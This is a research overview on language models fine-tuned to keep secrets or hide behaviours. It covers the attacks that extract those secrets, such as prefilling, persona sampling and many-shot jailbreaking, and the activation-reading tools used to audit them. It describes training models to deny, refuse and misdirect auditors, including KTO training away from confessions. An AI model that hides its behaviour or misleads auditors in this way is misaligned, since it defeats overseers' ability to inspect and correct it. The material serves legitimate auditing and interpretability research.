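# Does training a language model to resist extraction of a secret change how readable the secret is in its activations?

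## Secret-keeping models and the methods that read their activations

A secret-keeping model is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to use a piece of information without revealing it in its replies. Because the researchers choose the secret, they can check whether a method recovers it. Some methods use only the model's input and output text, while others use its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt to produce the next word.

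Suppose two such models, copies of the same original, both have the secret word "moon". A tester asks each for its secret and writes the opening words of the reply ("My secret is:") for the model to continue, an attack called prefilling. One model continues with "moon". The other, which has had more training against disclosure, continues with something harmless. That extra training could also make the secret harder to read from the model's activations, since it changes the weights they depend on. But the training examples only show replies that leave the word out, and a model could learn to imitate them while the layers that compute its hints stay the same.

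Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained pairs of models close to this one. For each of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book), they made a "cooperative" model, which gives hints without naming the word, and a "strict" model, whose training data also contain refusals of direct requests for the word. To interpret a comparison between such models, a reader needs to know what an activation is, how a secret gets into a model, and what the available reading methods can detect.

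### Inside the model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

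x → x + attention(x), and then x → x + feedforward(x)

The resulting running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

"Activation" here mostly means the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. A 20-token prompt in a 40-layer model produces 800 of these vectors, and a reading method takes some of them as input. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, describes two language models in which layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them from there. If a secret is stored this way, it may occupy a few directions at a few layers and positions and be absent elsewhere, so the choice of vectors matters.

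Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The secret-keeping models described below all use a cheap form of it, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and trains two thin matrices alongside it, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r (the rank) is small. The layer's output for an input x becomes

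h = W₀x + BAx

If d and k are both 4,000, the frozen matrix W₀ has 16 million entries, while the two trainable matrices, A and B, have 128,000 in total at rank 16. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the model begins fine-tuning as an exact copy of the original. After training, one can add BA to W₀ to get a single matrix, and subtract it to recover W₀.

This makes LoRA convenient for studying secrets. The added matrices contain everything the model learned in fine-tuning, including the secret and the habit of withholding it. A researcher can switch them off, even in only a few layers, and see what changes. The fine-tuned model also still uses the original weights, so researchers apply reading tools that they built for the original model. They assume that these tools still work on the fine-tuned model, which is often reasonable.

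### Three models with known secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made the models that most later work uses, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, to make the Taboo and User Gender models, and Meta's much larger Llama 3.3 70B to make the Secret Side Constraint model. Each model had a single round of fine-tuning on a mix of two kinds of examples. Some convey the secret or its use, and others, the concealment training, show the model declining to disclose it.

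The Taboo model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word and responds to guesses, but does not write the word. The researchers trained separate models for "gold", "moon" and "flag". The 300 training conversations never contain the secret word, so the model has to infer it from what the hints have in common. For "gold", the assistant mentions wedding rings, or says that alchemists dreamed of making the substance from lead. Another 150 examples show the model refusing demands for the word. The weakness of this design, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a reader can often guess the word from the hints too.

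The secret of the User Gender model is whether the user is a man or a woman. Its 500 main examples are first-person questions with answers that consistently fit one gender. When the user asks how much iron they need each day, the answer is 18 milligrams, with a reference to menstruation, in the female version and 8 milligrams in the male version. No example states the user's gender, so the model again has to infer it. In another 150 examples, the user asks for their own gender and the assistant declines to say. The researchers added 75 more in which the user asks about the assistant's gender, because earlier versions of the model had begun to mix up "my" and "your".

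The Secret Side Constraint model differs in that its secret arrives in the prompt. The user asks an ordinary question, followed by an instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that makes text look unreadable. For example, when the encoded instruction is to deliver the message as a telegram, the model answers in clipped phrases separated by "STOP". About 43,000 examples train it to follow encoded instructions about language, structure or syntax, and 5,000 train it not to decode them for the user. Llama 3.3 70B could already decode some Base64 before this fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model therefore conceals its own decoding of a string that is visible in the prompt.

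*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that fine-tuning a model on a few hundred examples about one narrow theme can bias its activations toward that theme, even on unrelated text. Such a bias would make a model's secret easy to read for reasons unrelated to secret-keeping. Cywiński and colleagues encountered this problem in an earlier draft, where they trained the Taboo and User Gender models without unrelated material. The Taboo word was then unrealistically easy to read from the activations. For the published models, they added ten times as much ordinary chat data as data introducing the secret.

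They also checked that each model uses its secret by comparing it with the original model, both with and without the secret stated in the prompt. For the Taboo test, they asked the model to think of any word and give one clear hint, and GPT-4 rated from 0 to 100 how well each of 1,000 hints fit the intended word. The User Gender test has 400 two-choice questions whose answers depend on the user's gender, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. For the Secret Side Constraint model, they combined 20 encoded instructions from outside the training data with ten everyday questions, and GPT-4.1 rated how closely the replies followed the instructions. All three fine-tuned models did far better than the originals without the secret in the prompt, and about as well as the originals with it.

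These tests show that a model can use its secret when a task requires it, but the secret may not be present in the activations on other prompts, such as one the model can simply refuse. A model can store a word in its weights without recalling it on a given prompt, and the methods below can only find what the model recalls.

### Probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier for activations. To train one, researchers run several models with known secrets on many prompts, save the activations, and label each with its model's secret. For each candidate secret, the probe has a weight vector w and an offset b, and it gives an activation h the score w·h + b. Fitting adjusts these numbers until the right candidate tends to score highest. Researchers then check whether it still does on activations left out of the fitting.

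Bersia and Gaintseva built theirs from 20 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, plus the original. For each prompt, they averaged the residual-stream vectors over the tokens of the reply, separately at layers 9, 18 and 27. A logistic regression then classified each average under one of six labels, the five words and "base" for the original model. Each probe used about 2,100 examples.

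The method takes little compute and can detect a signal too faint for the tools that produce words. But it needs a list of candidate words and labelled examples of each, so a probe fitted on those five words can never output "gold". Each word has its own handful of fine-tuned models, and activations from the same models appeared in both the fitting and test data. A probe could therefore score well by picking up a quirk of a particular model that is unrelated to its word. The researchers acknowledge this and treat their probes as evidence of a trace that is correlated with the secret. Holding out entire models from fitting would be a stricter test.

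The logit lens needs no fitting. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to a middle-layer activation, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranking of the vocabulary. If a Taboo model represents "moon" in its middle layers and the later layers suppress it, "moon" should rank high in the middle layers even though it never appears in the reply.

Researchers choose where to apply the lens by trial and educated guessing. For the Taboo model, Cywiński and colleagues chose layer 32 and the markers that open the assistant's turn, because earlier work had found that models store information about the assistant there. For User Gender, they used layer 23 and the first-person pronouns in the question, and for Secret Side Constraint, they used layer 50 and the encoded string. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, includes a logit lens tool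 that instead keeps only the positions where the prediction at layer 50 diverges sharply from the final one.

The lens returns a list of single tokens, which suits a one-word secret. An instruction to answer in the style of a telegram has no token of its own, so at best the lens will return some related ones. The lens also depends on the middle layers representing things in roughly the same coordinates as the output. It misses a secret represented any other way, even if a probe could easily read it. Several variants try to get around this. One compares the activation directly with the vectors for individual tokens. Bersia and Gaintseva subtract the original model's average activation before applying the lens, which removes what all assistant replies have in common. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses the ordinary lens alongside the Jacobian lens, which is fitted to each base model on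 a body of text.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The features come without labels, so researchers interpret them afterwards by looking at the texts on which a feature is most active or the tokens closest to its direction, or by asking a language model for a description.

Even a few active features per token add up to a long list, most of it about grammar or the topic of the prompt. Cywiński and colleagues rank the features by

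score(f) = (average activation of f at the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

where d is the share of all tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. Of two features that are equally active on the prompt, one that normally fires on one token in 10,000 scores four times as high as one that fires on one in ten. A small language model acting as auditor then receives the top features, either as descriptions or as lists of related tokens, and guesses the secret.

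Unlike a list of tokens, an autoencoder feature can represent a broad idea such as femininity. But Cywiński and colleagues used autoencoders that others had trained on the original Gemma and Llama models, so these may have no feature for a direction that emerged only in fine-tuning. For Llama, they used layer 50 because it was the only layer with a public autoencoder at the time.

### Methods that answer in words

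An activation oracle is a language model that accepts activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study with a LoRA adapter. To use it, one runs the secret-keeping model on some prompt and saves its activations, say three vectors from layer 18. The oracle's own prompt then names the layer, has three placeholder tokens (simply question marks), and ends with a question such as what the secret word is. When the oracle has processed this prompt through its second layer, the researchers add each saved vector v to the oracle's activation h at the corresponding placeholder:

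h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing v by its own length and multiplying it by the length of h makes the added vector as long as h, the vector already there. If h has length 50 and v has length 200, v is scaled to a quarter of its length before it is added. Activations from different layers vary widely in size, and with this rule the researchers don't have to calibrate each source separately. The oracle then runs as usual and writes its answer.

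The oracle learns to do this from about a million examples of three kinds:

- In 64,000 of them it answers questions about a conversation in which the assistant follows some special instruction, such as talking like a pirate.
- Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, on matters like the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement.
- The remaining 600,000 ask it to predict the text just before or just after the tokens that the activations came from. Web pages and chat logs supply these in any quantity, without human labels.

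The oracle is trained only on activations from the original model, not on any from fine-tuned models, such as the secret-keeping ones whose hidden words it is later asked about.

The main attraction of an oracle is this flexibility. It needs no list of candidates, takes in many vectors at once, and can report a whole instruction. But it doesn't show how it reached its answer, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that it will often guess wrongly without any sign of doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) adds that answers can be vague, and describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle may reconstruct the text behind the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. This matters little for the Taboo word as long as the activations come from a prompt and a refusal that reveal nothing about it. It is more serious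 for Secret Side Constraint, because an oracle built on Llama 3.3 70B could in principle recover the encoded string and decode it unaided. Its answer would then look the same as one that drew on the secret-keeping model's decoding.

There is also no single standard oracle. Bauer and colleagues feed in activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, inject them more strongly and use new conversational training data. Bersia and Gaintseva follow the original training recipe but add the vectors at the oracle's layer 18, without matching their length. When one of these oracles fails to name a secret, the cause may be the oracle itself, since it is a trained model with its own biases.

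Natural language autoencoders also produce text, but nobody asks them a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which consists of the model's lower layers only, receives the description and tries to produce the activation again. Training pushes down the average squared error

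‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward rises as the reconstruction error falls. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early runs drifted into gibberish. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries, written by another language model, of what a reader would have in mind at that point in the text. They also penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting behaviour.

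An oracle asked for a secret word can make up a plausible one, because the question reveals that a secret exists. The verbalizer gets no such cue, so its unprompted descriptions have some value as evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the method may recover information stored nonlinearly in activations, which linear probes and sparse autoencoders would miss. However, the verbalizer sometimes invents details. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, the company's researchers look for recurring themes and seek confirmation by other means before they fully trust a finding. Some content may also be impossible to describe in words.

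The verbalizer may also miss a secret because its training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the entire vector. A secret that makes up only a small part of the vector contributes little to the reconstruction, so the description could omit it even where a probe would find it.

The two methods also differ in how much compute they need. An oracle for Gemma 2 9B takes about 12 hours to train on a single high-end processor. For a Gemma model three times that size, the reinforcement learning stage of a natural language autoencoder alone took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. Once trained, the autoencoder generates several hundred tokens for each activation it reads.

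## What counts as resistance to prompt-based extraction

To compare a weak secret-keeping model with a strong one, a tester who can't see their activations can attack each model many times and count how often it reveals its secret. This success rate depends heavily on the attack, since a model may refuse every direct request and still reveal the secret when the tester prefills the start of its response.

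It is therefore better to describe resistance with a separate attack success rate for each family of attacks. One model is more resistant than another if none of its rates is higher and at least one is lower. If one model holds up better against prefilling and the other against another attack, neither is more resistant overall. An average over all attacks would still rank them, but the ranking would depend on how many attacks of each kind the tester included.

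### Five families of attack

The simplest attack is to ask the model for the secret. Testers usually add a pretext, since concealment training already covers plain requests. Cywiński and colleagues' direct prompts for their Taboo model include claims that the guessing game has ended or that the tester is a developer, and requests to spell or encode the word. The model was trained on a limited number of such requests, each followed by a refusal, so direct questioning tests whether it also refuses when the wording is new.

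In prefilling, a tester writes a compliant opening to the model's reply, which puts the model in a situation that those same training examples did not cover. The examples show refusals that start with the first word, and never a reply that starts to disclose something and then stops. The attack fails only if the model has learned to conceal the secret at every point in the reply.

In user persona sampling, the tester has the model write the user's next message. Chat models use special tokens to mark who is speaking in each turn, so a tester who controls these tokens can open a user turn and let the model complete it. This tests whether the model conceals the secret whichever speaker it writes as.

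Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant reveals secrets that a user asked it to keep, and then asks for the real secret. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts, and the attack uses this tendency to counter the model's training to withhold the secret. The attack generally gets stronger with more examples.

In raw text completion, the tester gives the model plain text with no system message, user or assistant roles, and the model continues it as it would have before chat training. If concealment depends on the chat format, it may not operate here. The standard version in *AuditBench* starts from the opening word of a letter and collects 50 continuations. The attack suits models that learned their secret from documents, because those documents are also plain text.

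### Resistant to some attacks and open to others

Cywiński and colleagues tried all of these except raw text completion on their three models. In each trial a smaller language model, the auditor, read the exchange and guessed the secret. It had one open guess at the Taboo word and a choice of two answers for User Gender, where blind guessing scores 50%. For Secret Side Constraint it made five guesses at the hidden instruction. GPT-4 rated how close each came in meaning, and the best one counted. The results, as percentages or scores out of 100, were:

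| Attack | Taboo | Secret Side Constraint | User Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Prefilling | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User persona sampling | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The auditor did little better than chance at identifying the User Gender model's secret when it asked questions or used many-shot jailbreaking, but it was almost always right when it used prefilling or persona sampling. A tester who had tried only the first two methods would have judged the model secure.

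The low many-shot figures are weak evidence of resistance because the prompt used generic examples and was limited to about 8,000 tokens, the most Gemma 2 9B can take in. In early trials, a prompt tailored to Secret Side Constraint, with examples of an assistant decoding other strings, worked better. The researchers left it out because an auditor would have to know in advance how the secret was encoded to write it.

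The success of prefilling can also depend heavily on how the opening is worded. Before the main test, the researchers compared ten openings for each model on separate validation prompts. For User Gender, the best opening led the auditor to the right answer 88% of the time, while five of the ten scored between 44% and 54%, no better than guessing. A tester who tried only those five would have concluded that the model resists prefilling. An attack's success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a better-chosen attack of the same kind could extract. For Secret Side Constraint, the wording hardly mattered, and all ten openings scored 98 or higher.

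The Taboo model looks much more resistant to extraction than the other two, but it had mostly learned to avoid writing the English secret word, and the concept behind the word was easier to extract. Cywiński and colleagues found that fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that one token. When they combined the attacks with a request for the word in another language, the success rate rose notably.

### Is concealment tied to the assistant role?

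Cywiński and colleagues explain why persona sampling works with a hypothesis from earlier work on a model with a hidden objective. A chat model can write for many speakers, but every refusal in the training data occurs in the assistant's turn. Fine-tuning may therefore teach the model that the assistant keeps the secret, without stopping it from revealing the secret when it writes as someone else.

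The results for Secret Side Constraint and User Gender fit this hypothesis, but they don't isolate the effect of the role. The researchers also wrote an assistant message and the first words of the user message that followed, choosing the combination that performed best in a validation sweep. The attack was therefore a kind of prefilling. Ordinary prefilling, which keeps the model in the assistant role, did nearly as well, so the opening words may account for most of the success in both cases.

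In a cleaner version from AuditBench, the model writes a user message with no opening supplied. One of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When models with this behaviour write as the user, they write messages from people who say they work at Anthropic, which points an investigator to the behaviour's trigger. The investigator learns what sort of users the model predicts without any admission from the assistant, and concealment training aimed at such admissions doesn't obviously prevent this.

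The Taboo model is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It rarely wrote its secret word even when writing as the user, so the suppression must extend beyond the assistant's turn. This may be partly because the secret word never appears in the training data, so the many user guesses there are all wrong.

The role hypothesis is probably partly right. The two models that gave way seem to conceal the secret when they write as the assistant and choose their own opening words. A tester can defeat this concealment by supplying the opening words while the model still writes as the assistant. It is unclear from these experiments whether changing only the role would be enough.

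### Refusing, denying and misdirecting

A success rate doesn't distinguish between the different ways models withhold secrets. The Taboo model admits to having a secret word but refuses to give it. The User Gender model is closer to denial, since it may reply that it has no information about the user's gender.

AuditBench also trains models to misdirect. To make training data, it used a language model to rewrite confessions, with instructions to replace the revealing parts with helpful content and to change the subject completely if necessary. The model that wrote the example conversations was told to offer a believable alternative explanation if a user noticed its odd behaviour, and to deny having hidden instructions if confronted about them.

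A refusal confirms to an auditor that there is something to find. A denial doesn't confirm this, but it is false, so the model's other answers may contradict it. Misdirection gives the auditor the least evidence because the reply looks like any other helpful answer. These forms of resistance could also affect the activations differently. A model can refuse without recalling the secret, but it seems to need some representation of a topic to steer a conversation away from it.

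### Three recipes for concealment training

The weakest method adds refusals of direct requests to the fine-tuning data, as Cywiński and colleagues did for all three of their models and Bersia and Gaintseva did for their strict ones. The data covers only requests the researchers thought of, whether or not those requests would have extracted the secret. It doesn't include prefilled replies, so it is not very surprising that prefilling succeeds against these models.

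AuditBench's two recipes start from attacks that worked. Its models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. To collect attacks, the researchers had one Claude model play PRISM-4 with the behaviour and another try to make it confess over several turns. They ran every attack plan once with prefilling and once without. The attacks therefore succeeded against a Claude model standing in for the Llama model, and the two may have had different weak points.

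For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a classifier scored each of the stand-in's replies from 1, a denial or ordinary behaviour, to 10, a detailed account of the hidden behaviour. A language model rewrote any reply that scored 7 or more. If the attacker had prefilled the reply, the rewritten version had to begin with the same words and then continue harmlessly. The training data therefore include replies that begin as confessions and turn into something else, which the refusal recipe lacks. The researchers then trained the Llama model to imitate the cleaned conversations.

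The strongest recipe also uses the original confessions, training the model away from them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh et al., 2024). The researchers collected pairs of replies in which the original scored at least 6 for confession and the filtered version at most 3, then labelled the filtered replies desirable and the originals undesirable. In both recipes, they added 1,000 conversations that display the hidden behaviour so that the model would not lose it while learning to hide it.

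KTO is one of several contrastive methods, which train on bad replies as well as good ones. Anthropic researchers have used another contrastive method, direct preference optimization (DPO), to train a model not to reveal a hidden objective. DPO requires a better and a worse reply to the same prompt, while KTO only requires each reply to be labeled good or bad.

### How the KTO signal differs from imitation

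KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference. For a prompt x and a reply y, let π(y|x) be the probability that the current model gives to the reply, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the reference gives to it. The comparison is

r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

This is zero at the start, positive if training has made the reply more likely, and negative if it has made it less likely. In the form given in *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, the loss for a single reply is

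λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if the reply is desirable

λ_U · σ(β(r − z₀)) if the reply is undesirable

and training minimises the average over all examples. The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first loss falls as a desirable reply becomes more likely, and the second falls as an undesirable reply becomes less likely.

The term z₀ estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the frozen copy, using mismatched prompts and replies from the same batch. A desirable reply has to gain more than this overall drift to count as an improvement. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the term, scores on two standard reasoning tests fell by about four points. β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and AuditBench sets it to 0.1. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, which is useful when one kind is much rarer.

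The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that, in the theory's terms, β controls risk aversion and the two weights control loss aversion.

A simplified example shows what the second loss adds. Suppose a user asks the flattery model what sets it apart. It gives a harmless answer with probability 0.2, a confession with probability 0.6, and one of various other harmless answers with the remaining 0.2. The training data contain the first answer as the good reply. Training now doubles its probability to 0.4, and the extra 0.2 can come from either of two places:

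- It comes from the confession, whose probability falls to 0.4.
- It comes from the other harmless answers, and the confession stays at 0.6.

Of SFT and KTO, only KTO directly trains the model away from confessing. SFT minimises −log π(y|x) for the good reply alone. If training roughly doubles the good reply's probability, this loss falls from 1.61 to 0.92, whether the added probability comes from the confession or from other answers. KTO also includes a loss for the confession. With β at 0.1, both weights at 1 and z₀ at zero, the losses for the good reply and the confession sum to 1.000 at the start. The sum falls to 0.983 if the added probability comes from other answers, and to 0.973 if it comes from the confession.

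SFT can still reduce confessions indirectly. Probabilities sum to one, so making the good reply more likely makes other replies less likely overall, usually including a confession that was likely before. But nothing in the training data marks the confession as a reply to avoid. If a new attack makes the good reply unnatural, the model has learned little about which of the remaining replies would reveal the secret.

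KTO training makes particular confessions very unlikely and then largely stops pushing their probability down. The strength of the push is proportional to the slope of the sigmoid, which is steepest at zero. With β at 0.1, the push falls to about 7% of its initial strength once r − z₀ reaches −40. A 100-token reply reaches that point when each token has become about a third less likely on average.

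The AuditBench recipes differ in more than the loss. KTO used half the learning rate of SFT, and its selection rule kept only examples with a clear gap between confession and harmless reply. Penalising confessions is the most plausible reason for any difference between the resulting models, but the learning rate and example selection could also contribute.

### How often AuditBench models confess

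AuditBench measures resistance by the confession rate, the share of replies that mention the hidden behaviour in response to prompts unrelated to it. Showing the behaviour does not count as mentioning it, so a model that flatters every user can still have a confession rate of zero. The researchers used 50 held-out prompts and prefills, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the replies. At least two of the held-out prefills also appear word for word in the list of prefills that the attacking model used to produce training data, so the test covers new prompts better than new prefills.

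Some of the models learned their behaviours from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which show the assistant displaying the desired behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents, such as reports of researchers discovering the behaviour in PRISM-4. According to Anthropic's March 2026 summary of *AuditBench*, the transcript models confessed on about 9% of the held-out prompts before any concealment training, and the document models on about 51%. After KTO, the rates were about 1% and 2%. SFT also lowered the rate for each behaviour, though by less than KTO, and document models still confessed more often than transcript models.

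The instructions for writing the documents required them to state that PRISM-4 does not admit to the behaviour and denies that it exists. Models trained on thousands of these documents still confessed 51% of the time, so training a model on documents that say it keeps a secret was not enough to make it do so.

The KTO figures from March probably describe an earlier set of models. While checking for side effects, the AuditBench researchers found that some KTO models continued past their own reply and wrote the user's next message. They traced this to the training data, where the reply meant as the good example was a user message in about 11% of the pairs. After they corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments, KTO still produced lower confession rates than SFT.

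Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, measured the document models separately. They asked 50 AuditBench questions four times each, under three system prompts that encouraged disclosure to different degrees. The SFT models confessed on average about 4% of the time under the neutral prompt, 7% under one that encouraged honesty, and 22% under the most direct one. The KTO models confessed 0.3% of the time under the most direct prompt. Changing the system prompt, without prefilling or changing the role, therefore raised the SFT models' confession rate fivefold. These rates are not directly comparable with the 51%, which comes from a different mix of prompts.

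Models can also confess to behaviours they don't have, so the baseline confession rate is not always zero. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that the original Llama 3.3 70B, which has none of these behaviours, falsely confessed to four of them on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Prasanna and colleagues also saw false confessions, but at lower rates. Under their most direct prompt, the original Llama model described a goal that matched the emotional-bond behaviour (trying to make users attached to it) 9% of the time, and one that matched self-promotion 6.5% of the time.

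The KTO models trained to have those two behaviours confessed to them at most 1% of the time, less often than a model without the behaviours. KTO seems to have trained them to avoid such admissions in general, true or false.

A model may also have a low confession rate because it can't describe its own behaviour. The transcript models confessed only 9% of the time even before they were trained to conceal anything, and Prasanna and colleagues suspect that such models lack this ability, which they call introspective access. The document models could clearly describe their behaviours at first, but Prasanna and colleagues think KTO probably damaged this ability as well as training the models to conceal their behaviours. They base this partly on the models' activations, but can't rule out that the KTO models are simply better at concealment.

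## What counts as a secret being readable in the activations

A model that never confesses may still represent its secret internally. Researchers who look for it often report that the secret is or isn't "readable", but this can mean any of five things:

- The model's weights store the secret, so there is some prompt on which the model would use it.
- The model recalls the secret on the prompt at hand, which means that it brings the secret into its activations there.
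- A probe can separate the secret from others, for instance by telling the activations of a "moon" model from those of a "leaf" model.
- The model's own vocabulary expresses the secret, so the logit lens ranks the secret word near the top.
- A decoder, such as an activation oracle, states the secret in words.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails, so each needs its own evidence.

### Where the five claims come apart

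A Taboo model that refuses a direct request may store its word in its weights without recalling it in its activations. Cywiński and colleagues found that the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped the auditor very little when their Taboo models were asked for the word directly, although the same models gave good hints. They think the word is present in the activations in only a fraction of such replies. Behaviour is often the best evidence of recall. If a model whose secret is "moon" writes a hint that fits the word, it must have used the secret while writing, even if a reading method fails to find it.

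A probe can also miss a secret that the model represents in its activations. Bersia and Gaintseva average the activations over the whole reply, which can be 80 tokens long. If "moon" appears with strength 4 at one of those 80 tokens and nowhere else, its strength in the average is 0.05. A linear probe also can't detect every pattern. Suppose the activations along two directions have the same sign for "moon" (both positive or both negative) and opposite signs for "leaf". A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the two values, and no choice of weights separates the two words.

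*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) may contain a real case of this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on biographies of invented people and checked that it had learned the facts. They then fitted a probe to identify facts such as a person's country or favourite food, each with at most ten possible answers. The probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time for people left out of the fitting. Alternatively, the model may not have recalled the facts on those prompts, in which case there was nothing for the probe to detect.

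A probe can distinguish a secret that the logit lens doesn't reveal, as in one of Bersia and Gaintseva's cooperative "book" models. The researchers supplied a neutral reply, such as "I understand", and read the activations at layer 18. Their probe made no errors on replies of this kind, but the logit lens, applied to the difference in activations from the original model, ranked "book" about 115,700th out of 151,936 tokens.

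The opposite happened with a "leaf" model. When it gave hints, the lens ranked "leaf" third or sixth, depending on whether one counts the token with a leading space. An oracle trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B named the word 90% of the time. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained an oracle on activations from a "leaf" model, and it named the word only 14% of the time. A probe on this second oracle's own activations was right 93% of the time, so the word was probably still present inside the oracle, which had apparently learned not to say it.

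Whether a decoder states a secret also depends on how it has to answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models with 20 different secret words. When the oracles answered freely, they were right 22% to 43% of the time. When the researchers instead scored each of the 20 words and took the most probable one, accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%. Almost all of the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. They were answers such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. Scoring the candidates found the right word in a third to a half of these cases.

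Of the five claims, a later one can also be true when an earlier one is false. For the "book" model above, the lens failed completely, but the oracle trained on the original model answered "book" 96% of the time, so a researcher couldn't have inferred one tool's result from the other's.

### The difference logit lens

To remove what all assistant replies have in common, Bersia and Gaintseva run the fine-tuned model and the original on the same set of prompts, average each model's activations at layer 18, and subtract one average from the other:

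δ = (1/n) Σ h_ft(x) − (1/m) Σ h_base(x)

Here h_ft(x) and h_base(x) are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on prompt x, and n and m are the numbers of activations in the two averages. The output layer then turns δ into a score for every token. Leaving aside the final normalisation, this is

scores = Wδ

where W is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. The rank of the secret word is one plus the number of tokens that score higher. A word that has nothing to do with δ should land near the middle of the vocabulary, at about 76,000. Bersia and Gaintseva checked this by shuffling the labels, and got median ranks between about 75,000 and 79,000.

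To see how the subtraction helps, suppose the secret word is "moon", activations have three entries, and the vocabulary has five tokens. The fine-tuned model's average activation is (4.1, 1.2, 0.8) and the original model's is (4.0, 1.0, 0.2). Subtracting the second from the first gives δ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.6).

| Token | Row of W | Score from the fine-tuned average | Score from δ | Score from δ with a refusal habit |
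|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (2, 0, 0) | 8.20 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| can | (1.5, 1, 0) | 7.35 | 0.35 | 1.85 |
| night | (0.5, 0, 1) | 2.85 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| moon | (0, 0.5, 2) | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| leaf | (0, 1, −1) | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The ordinary lens ranks "moon" fourth, behind words that begin many replies. "Moon" ranks first in the difference between the two models, because those other words score high in both and mostly cancel out.

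The last column shows a weakness of the method. Suppose fine-tuning also teaches the model to refuse, and this adds 1 to the first entry of its average activation. Then δ becomes (1.1, 0.2, 0.6), and "moon" falls to third place although its own score is still 1.30. The rank can therefore worsen because fine-tuning added something else, even if the model represents its secret just as strongly. This matters when comparing weak and strong concealment, because strong concealment training usually does add something else. Reporting the word's score along with its rank would help distinguish the two cases.

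The difference δ also depends on what the two models write. If a "moon" model hints at tides while the original model writes about something else, δ will contain the topic of tides, and therefore something related to "moon". In one cooperative "moon" model, the secret word ranked 6th when the model gave hints but 2,486th when the researchers supplied a neutral reply. Part of that gap may come from the text of the hints, and part may arise because the model recalls the word less strongly when it doesn't have to write a hint.

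### Recognising the model instead of the secret

Bersia and Gaintseva's probes were right more than 98% of the time at every layer they tested, even on prompts like "What is 15 times 27?" Random guessing among the six labels would be right 17% of the time. A model probably doesn't recall its secret word to multiply, and the probes could succeed even if it doesn't.

The probe was fitted and tested on activations from the same fine-tuned models, so it could have learned to recognise the models rather than their secret words. For each type of prompt, it was fitted on about 80 activations from every model and tested on another 20, and it had to memorise only four models per word. If the researchers had given the models arbitrary labels, such as colours, the probe might have done nearly as well.

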